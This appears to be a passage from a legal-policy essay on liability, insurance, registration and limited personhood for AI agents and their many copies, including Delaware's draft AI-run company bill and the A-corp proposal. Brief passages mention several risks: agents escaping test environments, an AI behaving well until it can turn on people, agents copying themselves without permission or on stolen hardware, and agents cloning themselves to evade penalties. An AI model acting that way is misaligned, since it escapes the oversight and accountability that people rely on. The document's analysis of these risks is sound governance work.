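The developer may be unable to pay either. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) judged it very plausible that a sudden liability of about $20 billion would bankrupt some leading AI start-ups, although OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to raise the money from investors. It considered xAI safer because xAI controlled a supercomputer, a physical asset that creditors can seize. These companies' finances have changed since 2025, but to raise money after a disaster, a company would still need investors to trust it just after its main product had failed everywhere at once. Zucca therefore wants developers not only to be liable for defects in their systems but also to hold capital against them in advance.

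### The case for keeping limited liability

Unlimited liability would remove owners' protection from a company's debts, but it would also make ordinary investment dangerous. Someone who had put $10,000 into a company could lose a house because of a decision by an agent they had never heard of. People with the most to lose would stay away, leaving AI companies in the hands of owners who also had too few assets to pay a judgment. Limited liability also lets small firms try useful things that might fail. Most of their creditors are lenders and suppliers who knew about the limit and could charge for the risk, so the objection to limited liability mainly concerns strangers harmed by accidents.

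*How to Count AIs* argues for keeping limited liability for A-corps, the human-owned, AI-run companies it proposes, with veil piercing or unlimited liability as fallbacks. An A-corp's AI managers need its money and computing power to pursue their goals. A lawsuit would take those resources away, so the managers have a reason to avoid causing harm even if they don't care about the law. A-corps whose managers waste their resources would tend to run out of money and disappear.

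An A-corp that goes bankrupt may lose future business as well as the money it holds. If it has $1 million and expects future business worth another $6 million, bankruptcy would cost it $7 million, which is just enough to make the care in the worked example worthwhile. But if the managers could start a new A-corp the next day with copies of themselves, the same skills and a clean record, they would lose little more than the $1 million. An A-corp needs an identifiable human owner, so a registry could refuse a new one to an owner whose last three had failed, though it would also need to detect owners who applied through relatives.

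Delaware's draft bill for AI-run companies would protect the owner from liability only if the company has enough capital and the owner has not used it to commit fraud or break the law, according to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*.

### What insurance can fix

A state could let owners keep limited liability but require each entity to carry insurance. In the ten-operation example, a fair premium for $10 million of cover is $10,000 a year if the entity takes no care and $2,000 if it does. An entity that spends $5,000 on care therefore saves $8,000 on its premium, however little money it has, so splitting the firm into ten no longer changes the incentive to take care.

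The insurance would have to be compulsory. As Shavell points out, if the person with $30,000 bought full cover for a liability of $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that person would not otherwise bear. Insurers must also be able to see how careful each customer is. If they can't, everyone pays the same premium, and a fully insured entity has no reason to take care. In that case a minimum asset requirement can work better than insurance.

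Identical copies probably make AI agents easier to insure, because an insurer can learn something about many customers by testing one model. Agents can also keep complete logs, which few human employees do.

But insurers have started to withdraw from covering AI liability. *Three Ceilings* (2026) reports that standard wording for excluding liability related to generative AI from general business policies became available on 1 January 2026. The wording does not give correlated failures as the reason. *Three Ceilings* finds the closest parallel in "silent cyber", where insurers discovered that old policies covered computer attacks they had never charged for. It also cites research that describes dependence on a few large models as the most novel feature of AI risk for insurers. For markets in expert services, the paper calculates what limits the penalty a provider can credibly promise for bad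 work. The provider's ability to pay was the limit in three of 24 cases with insurance and in eleven without it, assuming that a firm's own capital is 15% of its insured level.

Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, is more optimistic about physical harm. Logue uses "enterprise liability" in another sense, for a no-fault compensation scheme modelled on the one for injured workers. The scheme relies partly on the remaining risk being idiosyncratic, meaning that accidents happen separately. That assumption is reasonable for a robot that trips over a child's toy, but less so for a software update that makes every robot of one type misjudge distances on the same afternoon.

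Suppose an insurer covers a thousand companies for $10 million each. In one case, each company independently has a 0.1% chance of an accident per year. In the other, a shared defect has a 0.1% chance per year of causing accidents at all of them. Taking care reduces either chance to 0.02%.

| | Independent accidents | One shared defect |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year without care | $10 million | $10 million |
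| Expected claims per year with care | $2 million | $2 million |
| Money needed to pay every claim in 99.5% of years, without care | $40 million | None |
| The same, with care | $20 million | None |
| Total claims if the shared defect appears | | $10 billion |

Pooling works for independent accidents because an insurer with $40 million can pay nearly all claims. But premiums of $10 million a year would take a thousand years to cover the $10 billion loss from the shared defect.

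The table uses the European standard, which requires insurers to hold enough capital to survive a year with 99.5% probability. The required capital therefore reflects a one-in-200-year loss but may not reflect a one-in-1,000-year loss. Zucca warns that such a rule can leave almost no reward for preventing rare, shared failures. In the table, care halves the capital the insurer needs for independent accidents, but the insurer needs no capital for the shared defect, with or without care.

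The insurer is then judgment-proof too. If it holds $40 million for its other business, it can lose no more than that, even if claims come to $10 billion. Reducing the chance of the defect saves it about $32,000 a year, so it could profitably offer each customer a discount of at most $32 for using a better-tested model, compared with $8,000 if the accidents were independent. A regulator could see that the rule had kept insurers solvent and conclude that it was working, even though it gave nobody much reason to prevent the worst outcome.

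Insurers do cover some disasters that strike many customers at once, such as hurricanes, which regularly cost them tens of billions of dollars. They manage by sharing the risk with reinsurers and investors around the world. But if investors wanted 2% a year for keeping $10 billion available, the thousand companies would pay $200,000 each, or twenty times their expected harm. Insurers can also estimate the price of hurricane coverage from a long record of past storms, while no such record exists for defects in a model released three months ago.

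*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes to treat the worst AI accidents as the law treats nuclear accidents. The developer of a frontier model would be strictly liable, and victims could claim only from the developer. Its liability would have an upper limit, and it would have to insure up to that limit. The paper argues that compulsory insurance and a limit well above what the developer can pay would improve the incentive for care, because the developer's ability to pay already limits its liability. In the shared-defect example, a developer with $2 billion and a legal limit of $8 billion would have four times as much at stake as now, provided that its insurer could pay and lowered the premium for good testing.

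Under American nuclear law, the operators of all large reactors also contribute if an accident at one of them costs more than its own insurance covers. This is practical because the other reactors normally keep running and earning money. A similar fund paid for by the companies using one AI model would fail when it was needed, because every contributor would be facing claims of its own. A fund paid for by developers of different models would be more reliable, as long as their models did not share the fault.

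## Existing laws and bills, tested against copying

Lawmakers have mostly debated whether an AI system can be a legal person, and much less how many persons its copies would be. The rules they have written on personhood still affect how copies would be counted, but none of the main ones was designed with copies in mind.

### State bans on AI personhood

Idaho passed an early ban in 2022. Its statute says that AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements" "shall not be granted personhood". North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, land, plants, bodies of water and astronomical objects. The Idaho and Utah lists suggest that legislators were at least as worried about legal rights for nature as about legal rights for AI.

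Under a ban on legal personhood for AI systems, no copy can vote, donate or sue in its own name, however many are running. But a thousand firms that depend on the same model are already legal persons, so the ban does not address a mistake they all make at once.

The bans in Idaho and Utah probably don't reach companies run by AI either. A company with an AI manager is still a company, so one from Delaware could ask a Utah court to treat it like any other out-of-state business. Delaware's draft bill might cause trouble, because it defines "person" to include an AI agent where the word refers to the manager. The definition looks like a drafting convenience, but an opponent in Utah could argue that the state must not recognise it.

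Ohio's House Bill 469, which Representative Thad Claggett introduced in 2025, would go further. It would declare AI systems nonsentient, bar them from marrying or owning property, and prevent them from serving as a company's director, officer or manager. Owners and users would be responsible for the harm their systems cause. The bar on AI managers would stop a company from openly putting an AI agent in charge, but a human could take the title and approve whatever the agent proposed, and could do so for a thousand companies.

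The Ohio bill will probably lapse. WOWO's *Ohio AI regulations likely to stall as lawmakers approach December deadline* reports that after the November 2026 election, eight AI bills were waiting in the House committee that handles AI legislation. Claggett, who chairs the committee, considered none of them ready for a vote, and the session's deadline is in mid-December.

Missouri's AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act, which failed in 2025, resembled the Ohio bill. It also appears to have had the strongest provision against splitting responsibility, which would have let courts hold a parent company liable if it had deliberately underfunded a subsidiary to avoid paying for AI harm. Oklahoma's House Bill 3546, filed for the 2026 session, and the Kentucky proposal for 2027 are closer to Idaho's simple ban.

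A state can also exclude AI from particular roles. A Delaware law that took effect in April 2026 prevents AI agents and other nonhuman entities from holding licences as nurses or physicians, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Copying an AI system cannot increase the number of licensed nurses or physicians there, because no copy can hold a licence.

### Electronic persons and the EU AI Act

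The European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robots, which used the phrase "electronic persons", also asked the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, and a public register of individually numbered robots. Its definition of a smart robot required at least a minor physical body, so creating a new electronic person would have meant building a machine as well as copying a file. This would have slowed multiplication considerably. But a thousand delivery robots running on one model could still have become a thousand persons, and a fault in the model could have put all of them in debt at once.

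The Parliament abandoned the idea in 2020, when it resolved that AI systems did not need legal personality. The EU's AI Act of 2024 instead places duties on the people and companies behind a system. A provider develops a system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority in the course of its work. A thousand agents running on the same model have one deployer if a single firm runs them all and a thousand if a different firm runs each one, but the model has one provider either way.

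The Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on that provider, and they are heaviest for models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act defines partly by a risk's ability to spread at scale. A model is presumed to pose such risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also consider its number of users. The provider must evaluate the model and reduce the risks it finds. These duties suit correlated failures well because an operator can't escape them by dividing its agents among more companies.

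The AI Act doesn't decide who compensates the victims, but the revised Product Liability Directive partly does, for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. Individuals can claim for injury, damaged property and lost data. A company that loses money because its supplier's AI agent misread a contract would need another legal basis for its claim.

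### Software in charge of an ordinary company

The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that software can already control a company without being a legal person itself. A human forms an LLC as its only member, then adopts an operating agreement (the private contract that governs an LLC) that commits the company to follow a certain program's decisions. Finally, the human withdraws, and the agreement provides for the company to continue without members. The program now controls a company that can own property, make contracts and sue.

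The argument depends on how little LLC law requires. *Business Law Beyond Business* (Bayern 2021) cites Delaware's stated policy of giving "maximum effect" to freedom of contract in LLCs. The most obvious obstacle is the model statute's rule that an LLC dissolves after 90 days without a member. Bayern regards this as a default that the operating agreement can change. Two LLCs might also own each other, so that neither is ever without a member.

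Lynn LoPucki, another legal scholar, took up the argument in 2018 and predicted that states would not close the route because they compete for incorporation fees. A company that one state turned away could register in another. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, notes that several states have since passed laws recognising businesses governed by blockchain software. But the competition to loosen rules that LoPucki describes may hardly be necessary if an ordinary LLC already allows everything the software needs.

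The legal objection to an ownerless LLC is that courts read a statute as a whole. LLC statutes are written for companies with members who can receive profits and enforce the operating agreement, so a judge might refuse to believe that a legislature meant to allow a company that nobody owned. The practical objection is that banks must check who is behind an account, and an ownerless company has no one to name. A legislature could also rule out such companies by adding one sentence that requires a human or human-owned member. These objections make a lasting, ownerless company doubtful, but they are much weaker against an LLC whose human owner stays on and follows the software's advice.

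If the ownerless version worked, it would be the worst case for copying. A program controlling one LLC could form a second, put a copy of itself in charge and repeat the process, without any official deciding whether to allow another. Delaware has long charged an LLC $300 a year, so a thousand would cost $300,000 a year.

### Delaware's draft bill

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June, would bring AI-run companies under state supervision. It would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC), a legal person separate from its owner. An AIC would have exactly one owner, called its member, and an AI agent as its manager. The member could be a human or a Delaware company, but only entities could apply to the trial, so a human would have to form a company first. An AIC could not be the member of another AIC, which rules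 out Bayern's pair of companies that own each other.

The agent manages the business and must document each of its actions in a signed record. If the AIC loses its agent, the member has 30 days to choose another and must run the company in the meantime. Only the member can sue to enforce the AIC's rights. This modestly hinders mass litigation by copies, though a member that was itself a company could automate the decision to sue.

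Courts would presume that the agent intended the foreseeable results of its actions, and that both the agent and the AIC knew anything the agent could derive from its training. So if a claimant proved in one case that a model's training had taught it about a certain danger, people suing other AICs that used the same model could rely on the same evidence.

An AIC counts as adequately capitalized if it passes five tests:

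- it can continue as a going concern;
- it has enough capital for its line of business;
- it can pay its debts as they fall due;
- its assets exceed its liabilities, including possible future ones, by more than a minimum amount;
- it holds at least that minimum in cash or similar assets.

The Delaware Secretary of State would choose the minimum, and the draft gives no figure.

Owning the AIC does not by itself make the member liable for the company's debts. *How to Count AIs* would give the owners of an A-corp the same protection. If the AIC was adequately capitalized when it acted, a court also can't hold the member liable solely because the AIC was its instrument or agent. This would remove a common ground for veil piercing. The member is liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law, or let the AIC do business that the member knew or should have known was outside the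 AIC's stated purpose.

The member must also add money whenever needed to keep the AIC adequately capitalized, and the AIC's creditors can enforce that duty. Read literally, this duty could undo much of the member's protection from liability. If an AIC suddenly owed $10 million, the member would have to add money until the AIC's assets exceeded $10 million plus the required minimum. But the draft also frees the member from liability "by way of contribution or otherwise", and a court might limit the duty to shortfalls that existed before the accident. Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that the law professor Ann Lipton has questioned whether an AIC would give owners the intended protection.

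AICs could exist only within a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state can waive some of its rules. A committee with ten voting members, including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice, would decide on each application. Each "innovation", which the draft defines as the use of an AI agent to conduct business in a novel manner, would need its own application. The applicant would have to describe the risks, explain how it would end the test and swear that it can shut the agent down. An AIC could do business only with other entities, not with individuals, and would have to tell them who its member was and that the state did not endorse it.

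The sandbox's administrator could immediately suspend a participant and order an AIC dissolved, for example if there were reasonable grounds to believe the participant was about to break the law. Each test could last 24 months and the sandbox 30 months. The Act would expire 36 months after enactment unless legislators extended it.

Some accounts describe safeguards that the June text doesn't contain. Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) mentions an attorney reviewing the logs, and *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), an article by the Canadian law firm Fasken, describes limits built into the AI. These safeguards may come from later work on the proposal.

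### One owner and a thousand AICs

Suppose the trading firm from the copper example applies for 1,000 AICs, all with agents running on one model. The draft sets no cap on AICs per member or per model, but its wording suggests that each approval covers one company, because a successful applicant may create "an AIC" and receives one registration number for it. The firm would therefore need 1,000 approvals.

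The committee would have good grounds to refuse most of them. Once it had approved one copper-trading agent, a second identical one would hardly be novel. The firm could respond by describing 1,000 slightly different innovations, with one AIC trading in the morning and another in the afternoon. The administrator would have ten business days to review the applications, so if all 1,000 arrived together it would have to review 100 a day. The committee would then normally have 30 days to decide, with one possible 30-day extension. The draft doesn't provide for automatic approval if either runs late, and applicants can't appeal a refusal. The committee could therefore easily limit the number of AICs, but no rule requires it to.

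If the committee approved them all and the firm put $100,000 into each, the totals would be:

| | One AIC | 1,000 AICs |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's capital | $100,000 | $100 million |
| Annual tax | $1,000 | $1 million |
| AICs that dissolve if the owner goes bankrupt | 1 | 1,000 |
| Models named in the public register | None | None |

The tax would do little to discourage splitting. In the earlier example, dividing ten risky operations among separate entities gained the firm $60,000 a year, while the tax on ten AICs is $10,000. The minimum capital requirement applies to each AIC separately, so it fails for the reason Zucca gives.

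Suppose again that 200 of the AICs fail to deliver their copper. Together they owe $80 million and hold $20 million. The buyers might argue that companies with $100,000 each never had enough capital for contracts of this size. If a court agreed, the firm would lose its special protection, and the buyers could try to prove that the AICs were merely its instruments.

If the court found that the AICs had been adequately capitalized, the outcome would depend on how it read the duty to add money. On the literal reading, the firm would owe the 200 AICs enough to cover the missing $60 million. The firm's remaining wealth is in the other 800 AICs, which hold $80 million. Creditors with a judgment against the firm could claim the profits those AICs paid out, and a court could order the sale of the firm's interests in them. On the narrow reading, the buyers would lose the $60 million.

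Under the literal reading, one group's failures could also close the healthy companies. If the claims bankrupted the firm, it would automatically cease to be a member of all 1,000 AICs, and an AIC without a member dissolves. The 800 companies that had done nothing wrong would close, and their customers would all have to find new suppliers at the same time.

The firm could avoid much of this by forming 1,000 ordinary LLCs and having each apply for one AIC. The duty to add money would then fall on 1,000 separate members. Each would have to prove that it was adequately capitalized when it applied, but the draft requires only the AIC to maintain capital afterward. Delaware's public records don't name an LLC's owners, so the copper exchange would see 1,000 different members and might fail to combine their holdings. The draft doesn't require applicants to disclose their ultimate owners, although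 the committee could add that question to the application form. The ban on AICs owning AICs has a similar gap, because an AIC could apparently own an ordinary LLC that then applies to become the member of a new AIC.

A shared fault among AICs with unrelated owners would be harder for the state to handle. The public certificate of formation lists the member and the purpose but not the model, and it can't include extra information. The administrator could demand the participants' records to find out which companies used a faulty model. The administrator can suspend participants only one at a time, but can also issue emergency rules that last 60 days, and such a rule might be able to halt every AIC using that model.

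The logs could be one of the trial's most useful products. If many AICs faced similar choices, officials could compare their signed logs and estimate how often agents on the same model made the same mistakes. Outsiders could not do this, because records participants submit are exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. The committee may publish results, but the draft doesn't require it to report on models or correlations.

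### The dispute over the bill

Supporters think AI-run business is coming whatever Delaware does. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that a legal form creates a defined entity to hold responsible and seek damages from, and that the activity would otherwise move offshore. John Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the state's partnership with industry on AICs, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. In 2023, Nay argued that nothing in several states' laws clearly prevents an AI agent from running a company with no human in charge. Quinn reports that an AI agent called Luna already decides on stock and prices and hires employees at a shop in San Francisco.

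The law on responsibility for what AI agents do is currently untidy. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a founder who starts a company with AI agents instead of staff. If the agent that writes the investment pitch misleads investors, they can't sue it, and it may be difficult to hold the founder liable. An AIC would give the investors a defendant, but so would an ordinary company, and an ordinary company would not give the founder the AIC's extra protection against claims that the company was merely the founder's instrument.

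Critics focus on that protection. The law professor David Hoffman called the AIC "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about outsourcing liability, according to WHYY. Andrew Baker, also a law professor, expects the shield to be too generous and to lack a developed policy reason, according to the Financial Times, as cited in TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. State Representative Frank Burns told Delaware Public Media that the protection would encourage riskier models. Patibanda-Sanchez answers that the aim is to define where liability falls, not to block it. The draft's duty to add money is unclear, so either prediction could prove right. Legislators could settle the matter by rewriting two sections.

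Fasken also reports the objection that the threat of lawsuits is only part of what keeps companies honest. Directors and managers can also lose their jobs and reputations or go to prison, and they have consciences. An AIC has nobody in that position except the person behind the member. With 1,000 AICs, that person would have little chance of knowing what each one was doing.

Reports of agents escaping from test environments have added to the doubts. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee behind the draft, afterwards distinguished those technical sandboxes from a legal one, comparing the first to a firewall and the second to a fire code. The distinction is fair, but a legal sandbox also depends on somebody being able to stop the agent, and the draft relies on the applicant's sworn statement that it can terminate its agent.

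WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency on AI-run companies* describes a letter from James Comer, the committee's Republican chair, warning that AICs could protect powerful AI companies from responsibility for reckless actions. Comer also feared that hidden interests could use Delaware's proposed rules to lock out competitors, and he asked for documents by 9 November.

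As of late November 2026, nobody had introduced the bill. Representative Krista Griffith, a member of the subcommittee, said in October that the full AI Commission still had questions about it. Fasken expects the bill to come up when legislators return in January 2027. It would need a three-fifths vote in each house because it imposes a tax.

Delaware has a financial reason to welcome large numbers of AICs. Spotlight Delaware reports that company taxes and fees supply more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and that Patibanda-Sanchez described a new type of company as a huge benefit to that income. At $1,000 each, a million AICs would bring in another $1 billion a year. Patibanda-Sanchez hopes to move the AIC out of the sandbox and into permanent law if the trial goes well. That would remove the committee's case-by-case approval, which is the draft's only real check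 on how many AICs one owner can have, and legislators would have to add a new limit to replace it.

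## Rules designed for many copies

Case-by-case approval is one way to limit what copies can do with legal status. Other proposals change who pays for harm, what officials can see, or which rights an AI system can hold. They address different problems, so a rule that stops copies from multiplying votes may do nothing about a mistake they all make.

### How an A-corp works

*How to Count AIs* proposes the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, to connect each AI agent's acts to a human and to make penalties fall on agents that share a goal. A human forms the A-corp and must disclose that they own it. A sale of the A-corp takes effect only when it is recorded in a public register, as with land. The register also holds the A-corp's number and its public key, which anyone can use to check a digital signature made with the matching private key.

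The owner gives the private key to an AI manager. Every contract, payment or legal settlement must carry a certificate signed with that key, or it doesn't legally count as the A-corp's act. The manager can delegate by issuing tokens with limits. One agent might be able to inspect network settings but not change them, while another could spend up to $100. If the register published these limits, a seller's software could check in under a second whether an agent had authority to sign a $10,000 contract.

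An ordinary company can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee acted outside their job, but an A-corp could not, because anything done with its certificate counts as its own act. In the story of the householder and the defence contractor's network, investigators could trace the token used for the break-in to the master key, and from there to a human owner.

The proposed scheme would eventually be compulsory for agents that take significant actions in public, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle has no chance to check its certificate beforehand, and some buyers would prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. Businesses would therefore have to check agents' credentials and could share liability if they didn't. A lighter version would cover only areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern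 AI Agents* (2026), a short restatement of the case, compares this to the invention of the corporation, which gave people harmed by a sprawling business a registered entity to sue.

The more ambitious claim is that A-corps would sort AI agents by their goals without anyone having to read those goals. Agents need money and computing power to do almost anything, and they would hold both through an A-corp. A manager that gave full powers to an agent with different goals could lose everything, with no right to sue, so it would share broad control only with agents it was confident had the same goals.

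For example, one instance of Claude is told to book a flight to Istanbul and another is told to book one to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul instance holds the key, it might let the other find a car to the airport but not buy plane tickets. Exact copies are easier to trust, unless each wants to be the one that helps the user.

Managers will sometimes misjudge other agents. But *How to Count AIs* predicts that A-corps whose managers fight each other will waste their money and disappear, leaving those whose managers share goals. A fine on a surviving A-corp would then take resources from the agents best able to prevent the next offence.

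### One owner with many A-corps

In a footnote, the article answers the worry that A-corps would multiply. Registering and funding each one costs money, and dividing a business makes it harder to run, which is why AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries. But an owner can gain from far fewer entities. In the earlier example, splitting ten risky operations among ten entities gained the firm $60,000 a year. Fees would have to exceed about $6,700 a year for each of the nine extra entities to remove that gain.

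*How to Count AIs* says its proposal works whether or not agents care about their copies, provided that the copies are in the same A-corp. But copies that share a goal could be in different A-corps. Suppose an owner forms 1,000 A-corps on one model, each with $100,000, and all the managers aim to grow the owner's whole business. A judgment that bankrupts one A-corp costs that business 0.1% of its money. The managers could put the riskiest contracts in whichever A-corps had the least to lose. Punishing one A-corp would then be like punishing only one of the twins who are happy as long as either succeeds.

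Scarce resources give a manager a reason to keep agents with different goals out of its A-corp, which explains why one A-corp might contain one coherent agent. But they give it no reason to keep agents with the same goals in a single A-corp, so the theory doesn't rule out one agent occupying several.

Penalties work much better if each manager cares only about its own A-corp. But the managers may still make the same mistake, and eliminating badly run A-corps would do little to correct it, because competition can favour better designs only when designs differ. Competition also rewards whatever makes money, including harm that nobody detects, and outsiders bear the losses from failures in the meantime.

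*How to Count AIs* suggests other repairs besides the fallbacks of veil piercing and unlimited liability. Legislators could license A-corps to grow only as they built a record of trustworthy conduct, or require developers to vary their training so that AI systems did not all acquire the same goals. Licences that limit size would help with copies only if officials counted all the A-corps under one owner together.

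The article also replies to broader objections. One is that it treats software as human. The article answers that penalties can work on a system that pursues goals, even if it feels no fear or desire. Another objection is that an AI system might behave well until it was rich enough to turn on people. The article replies that courts could see and seize an A-corp's assets, that a lawful route to resources makes breaking the law less attractive, and that other A-corps would defend a system of trade they profit from. This last argument is weak if most A-corps run on one model, because the defenders might turn on people at the same time.

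The remaining objection is that A-corps could come to own most of the economy. *How to Count AIs* replies that the profits of automation would otherwise go to someone else, perhaps a few AI companies, and that voters could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. This remedy works only if people keep control of taxation, which is a strong reason not to include the vote in any rights given to A-corps.

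### Identifiers and registers

Officials can't apply most limits on copies without knowing which agent acted and who runs it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers for individual instances. An ID would combine a unique string with details such as the instance's past incidents, safety tests or deployer. It could also link an instance to the one that created it. If an agent started a thousand copies to run a propaganda campaign, an investigator who found one could trace the rest.

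Someone could forge an ID or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Digital signatures make forgery difficult, and software can tie an ID to a particular output. A harder problem is that users who run a model on their own hardware can leave the ID out. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments for now. For example, a payment service might process requests without an ID more slowly, but should not refuse them.

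An AI system can have an ID without being a legal person. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering each system as a legal object tied to at least one identified person or company. Software would check the system's acts against contracts and legislation while the system worked, and the responsible party could revoke the system's authority. Registration would help a court find a defendant, but the defendant might still be a company with almost no money.

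*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) describes three levels of registration for agents. The lowest gives an agent an identifier, the middle one adds legal protections as an incentive to join, and the highest requires a surety bond, which is a third party's promise to pay if the agent can't. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) argues that letting people sue an agent in its own name would require the agent to have assets a court could seize. A bond is better than a small deposit because the company behind it has a reason to check the agent. But a company that had bonded 50,000 copies could fail because of a single fault they all shared, and so could an insurer.

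Registers differ in how much they force people to reveal. AI Frontiers describes profiles held by a neutral third party, which a business could ignore for a small purchase and check for a large one. The third party would keep the owner's identity private unless legal proceedings required disclosure. This system is cheap and protects privacy, but businesses are least likely to make an optional check when both sides want to hide.

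The IETF technical draft *Agent Identity Registry* (2026) would make false identities expensive by tying each identity to a physical security chip or card whose secret key nobody can copy. If a device cost $50, then 50,000 identities would cost $2.5 million. This would help limit fake members of the public, but it would not limit the number of copies, because one device could sign for a thousand agents.

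### Adding up what one owner controls

The law could use a register of owners to add up liability across all the entities that one person or company controls. Zucca recommends this in the abstract that Solum reprinted, to address how easily a business can be split.

A moderate version would pool the assets of the linked entities without touching the owner's house and savings. In the example of ten operations, someone harmed in a $10 million accident could collect from all ten entities instead of one. The firm would again have $10 million at stake, so spending $5,000 on care would again save it $8,000. Unlike veil piercing, this would not require the victim to show that an entity was underfunded, that its owner had mixed its money with their own, or that it concealed a fraud. Lenders could still agree to collect only from the entity they lent to, since they can check its finances first and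 charge for the risk.

Control is difficult to define. If it meant owning more than half of an entity, an owner could sell 51% of each one to a cousin and keep running them all. A better test would also depend on who pays for the computing, who receives the profits and who can change the agents' instructions. But a test based on instructions alone would be too broad, because a software supplier that sends the same standard instructions to 200 unrelated shops doesn't control the shops, especially if each can edit or reject them.

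Pooling does not address a fault shared by companies with unrelated owners. For that problem, Zucca proposes developer liability backed by capital. Zucca also wants regulators to judge capital rules by both the incentives they create and whether they keep firms solvent. In practice, the developer's capital would have to reflect how much a shared defect could cost, even if one were unlikely in any given year.

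Of the proposals, this one best targets correlated mistakes, but it has two drawbacks. Small developers might be unable to raise the capital, and if they left the market, more agents would run on the few models that remained. The rule also works poorly for models that anyone can download. A developer that gives its weights away earns nothing from each use, so full liability might end free releases. Exempting those models would push the riskiest users towards them. One compromise would transfer the duty to whoever runs a downloaded model on a large scale.

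### Caps and thresholds

Bostrom and Shulman want society to regulate how AI systems reproduce, for reasons beyond protecting elections. Without regulation, they argue, the systems that copy themselves fastest may come to dominate the future, regardless of what existing voters value. They also fear that someone could copy one unusually compliant mind to create an enormous underclass, exploited even if every copy consented to its work. A licence could require the maker to show that each new mind would have a good life. That condition would be reasonable for beings with interests of their own, but it doesn't justify limiting copies of ordinary software.

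A legislature could cap the number of AI legal persons, the number of running instances or the number of stored copies of the weights. Capping legal persons is the easiest, since an official can refuse to register another. This cap would stop entitlements from multiplying, but it would not limit agents that act without legal status.

A cap on running instances would limit the damage from a shared fault, but it would be hard to enforce because the number of agents on a job can go from ten to a thousand within minutes. An operator could also stay under the cap by giving each agent faster hardware and more work.

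Agents might also copy themselves without permission. *How to Count AIs* suggests that A-corps would discourage this, because an escaped copy would have no lawful money and sellers of computing power would prefer customers they could sue. That argument is reasonable for a copy that has to rent its hardware, but not for one that steals it. Blycha and colleagues cite an October 2026 report from Anthropic that AI models may be able to replicate themselves without access to a data centre. They expect unregistered agents with this ability, combined with slow government action, to cause broad economic instability.

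Thresholds allow copying but add duties as the number of copies grows. Operators might have to register at one threshold, test for shared errors at a higher one and hold capital at the highest. Officials would need to count all agents under common control together, or operators would split them into groups just below a threshold. Duties that rose with each additional agent would be harder to avoid than a large burden that began at the ten-thousandth.

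The number of agents is a poor trigger on its own, because a million agents that suggest recipes may be less dangerous than a hundred that manage a power grid. A better trigger would compare the loss if all the agents on one model failed together with the money available to pay for it. How similar the agents are would also matter, because agents that rarely failed together would need less capital than agents that usually did.

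### Granting some rights and withholding others

Lawmakers could avoid some of these problems by choosing carefully which rights to grant. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of personhood as a bundle to AI and argues that societies can assemble different bundles to solve different practical problems. One such bundle, "sanctionability without suffrage", would let a court penalise an AI system that had no vote.

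Leibo and colleagues use the ship as their main precedent. When a ship causes damage and its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, a maritime court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the claim. A court could similarly seize the money or software of an AI agent whose owner had died or could not be found. Leibo and colleagues think requiring every agent to have a human sponsor is not enough, because they expect ownerless agents to be common.

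One proposal sketches three kinds of AI person. A chartered entity could own property, make contracts and exist indefinitely, but would have to keep to a stated purpose, be transparent, maintain itself and avoid harm to the wider system. A flexible entity would have the same rights and duties except for the fixed purpose. A temporary entity would give up the right to exist indefinitely and would have to delete itself under set conditions.

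Separating these rights handles the multiplication of entitlements very well. A legislature could withhold votes, campaign donations and basic income, which copies multiply most harmfully. It could also make short-lived agents temporary entities, so that nobody had to store them forever. But all three kinds of entity could own property and make contracts, the powers that let responsibility be split. Leibo and colleagues suggest that each agent could have registered capital or insurance, modelled on the Roman *peculium*, but a fixed fund for each agent has the same weakness as a capital requirement for each company.

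An AI agent might evade a penalty by cloning itself and obtaining new credentials, much as a dishonest director closes an indebted company and opens another. One proposed response is to give each agent a permanent identity and punish only the agent at fault. Another is to treat an agent as part of a network, so that its copies inherit its reputation, its supervisors face milder penalties and its peers may go on probation.

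The network approach suits copies better. If one agent's mistake came from its weights, letting other agents with the same weights carry on as normal would be reckless. Extra inspections for all the copies would make sense even if the others had done nothing wrong. Fining them all would be harder to justify, because a copy working for an unrelated owner may have had no way to prevent the harm.

Leibo and colleagues also welcome having several authorities offer different bundles, because this allows experiments and compromise. But an operator could then register its copies wherever the bundle was most generous. A country could protect itself by recognising foreign AI persons only for the powers it grants to its own.

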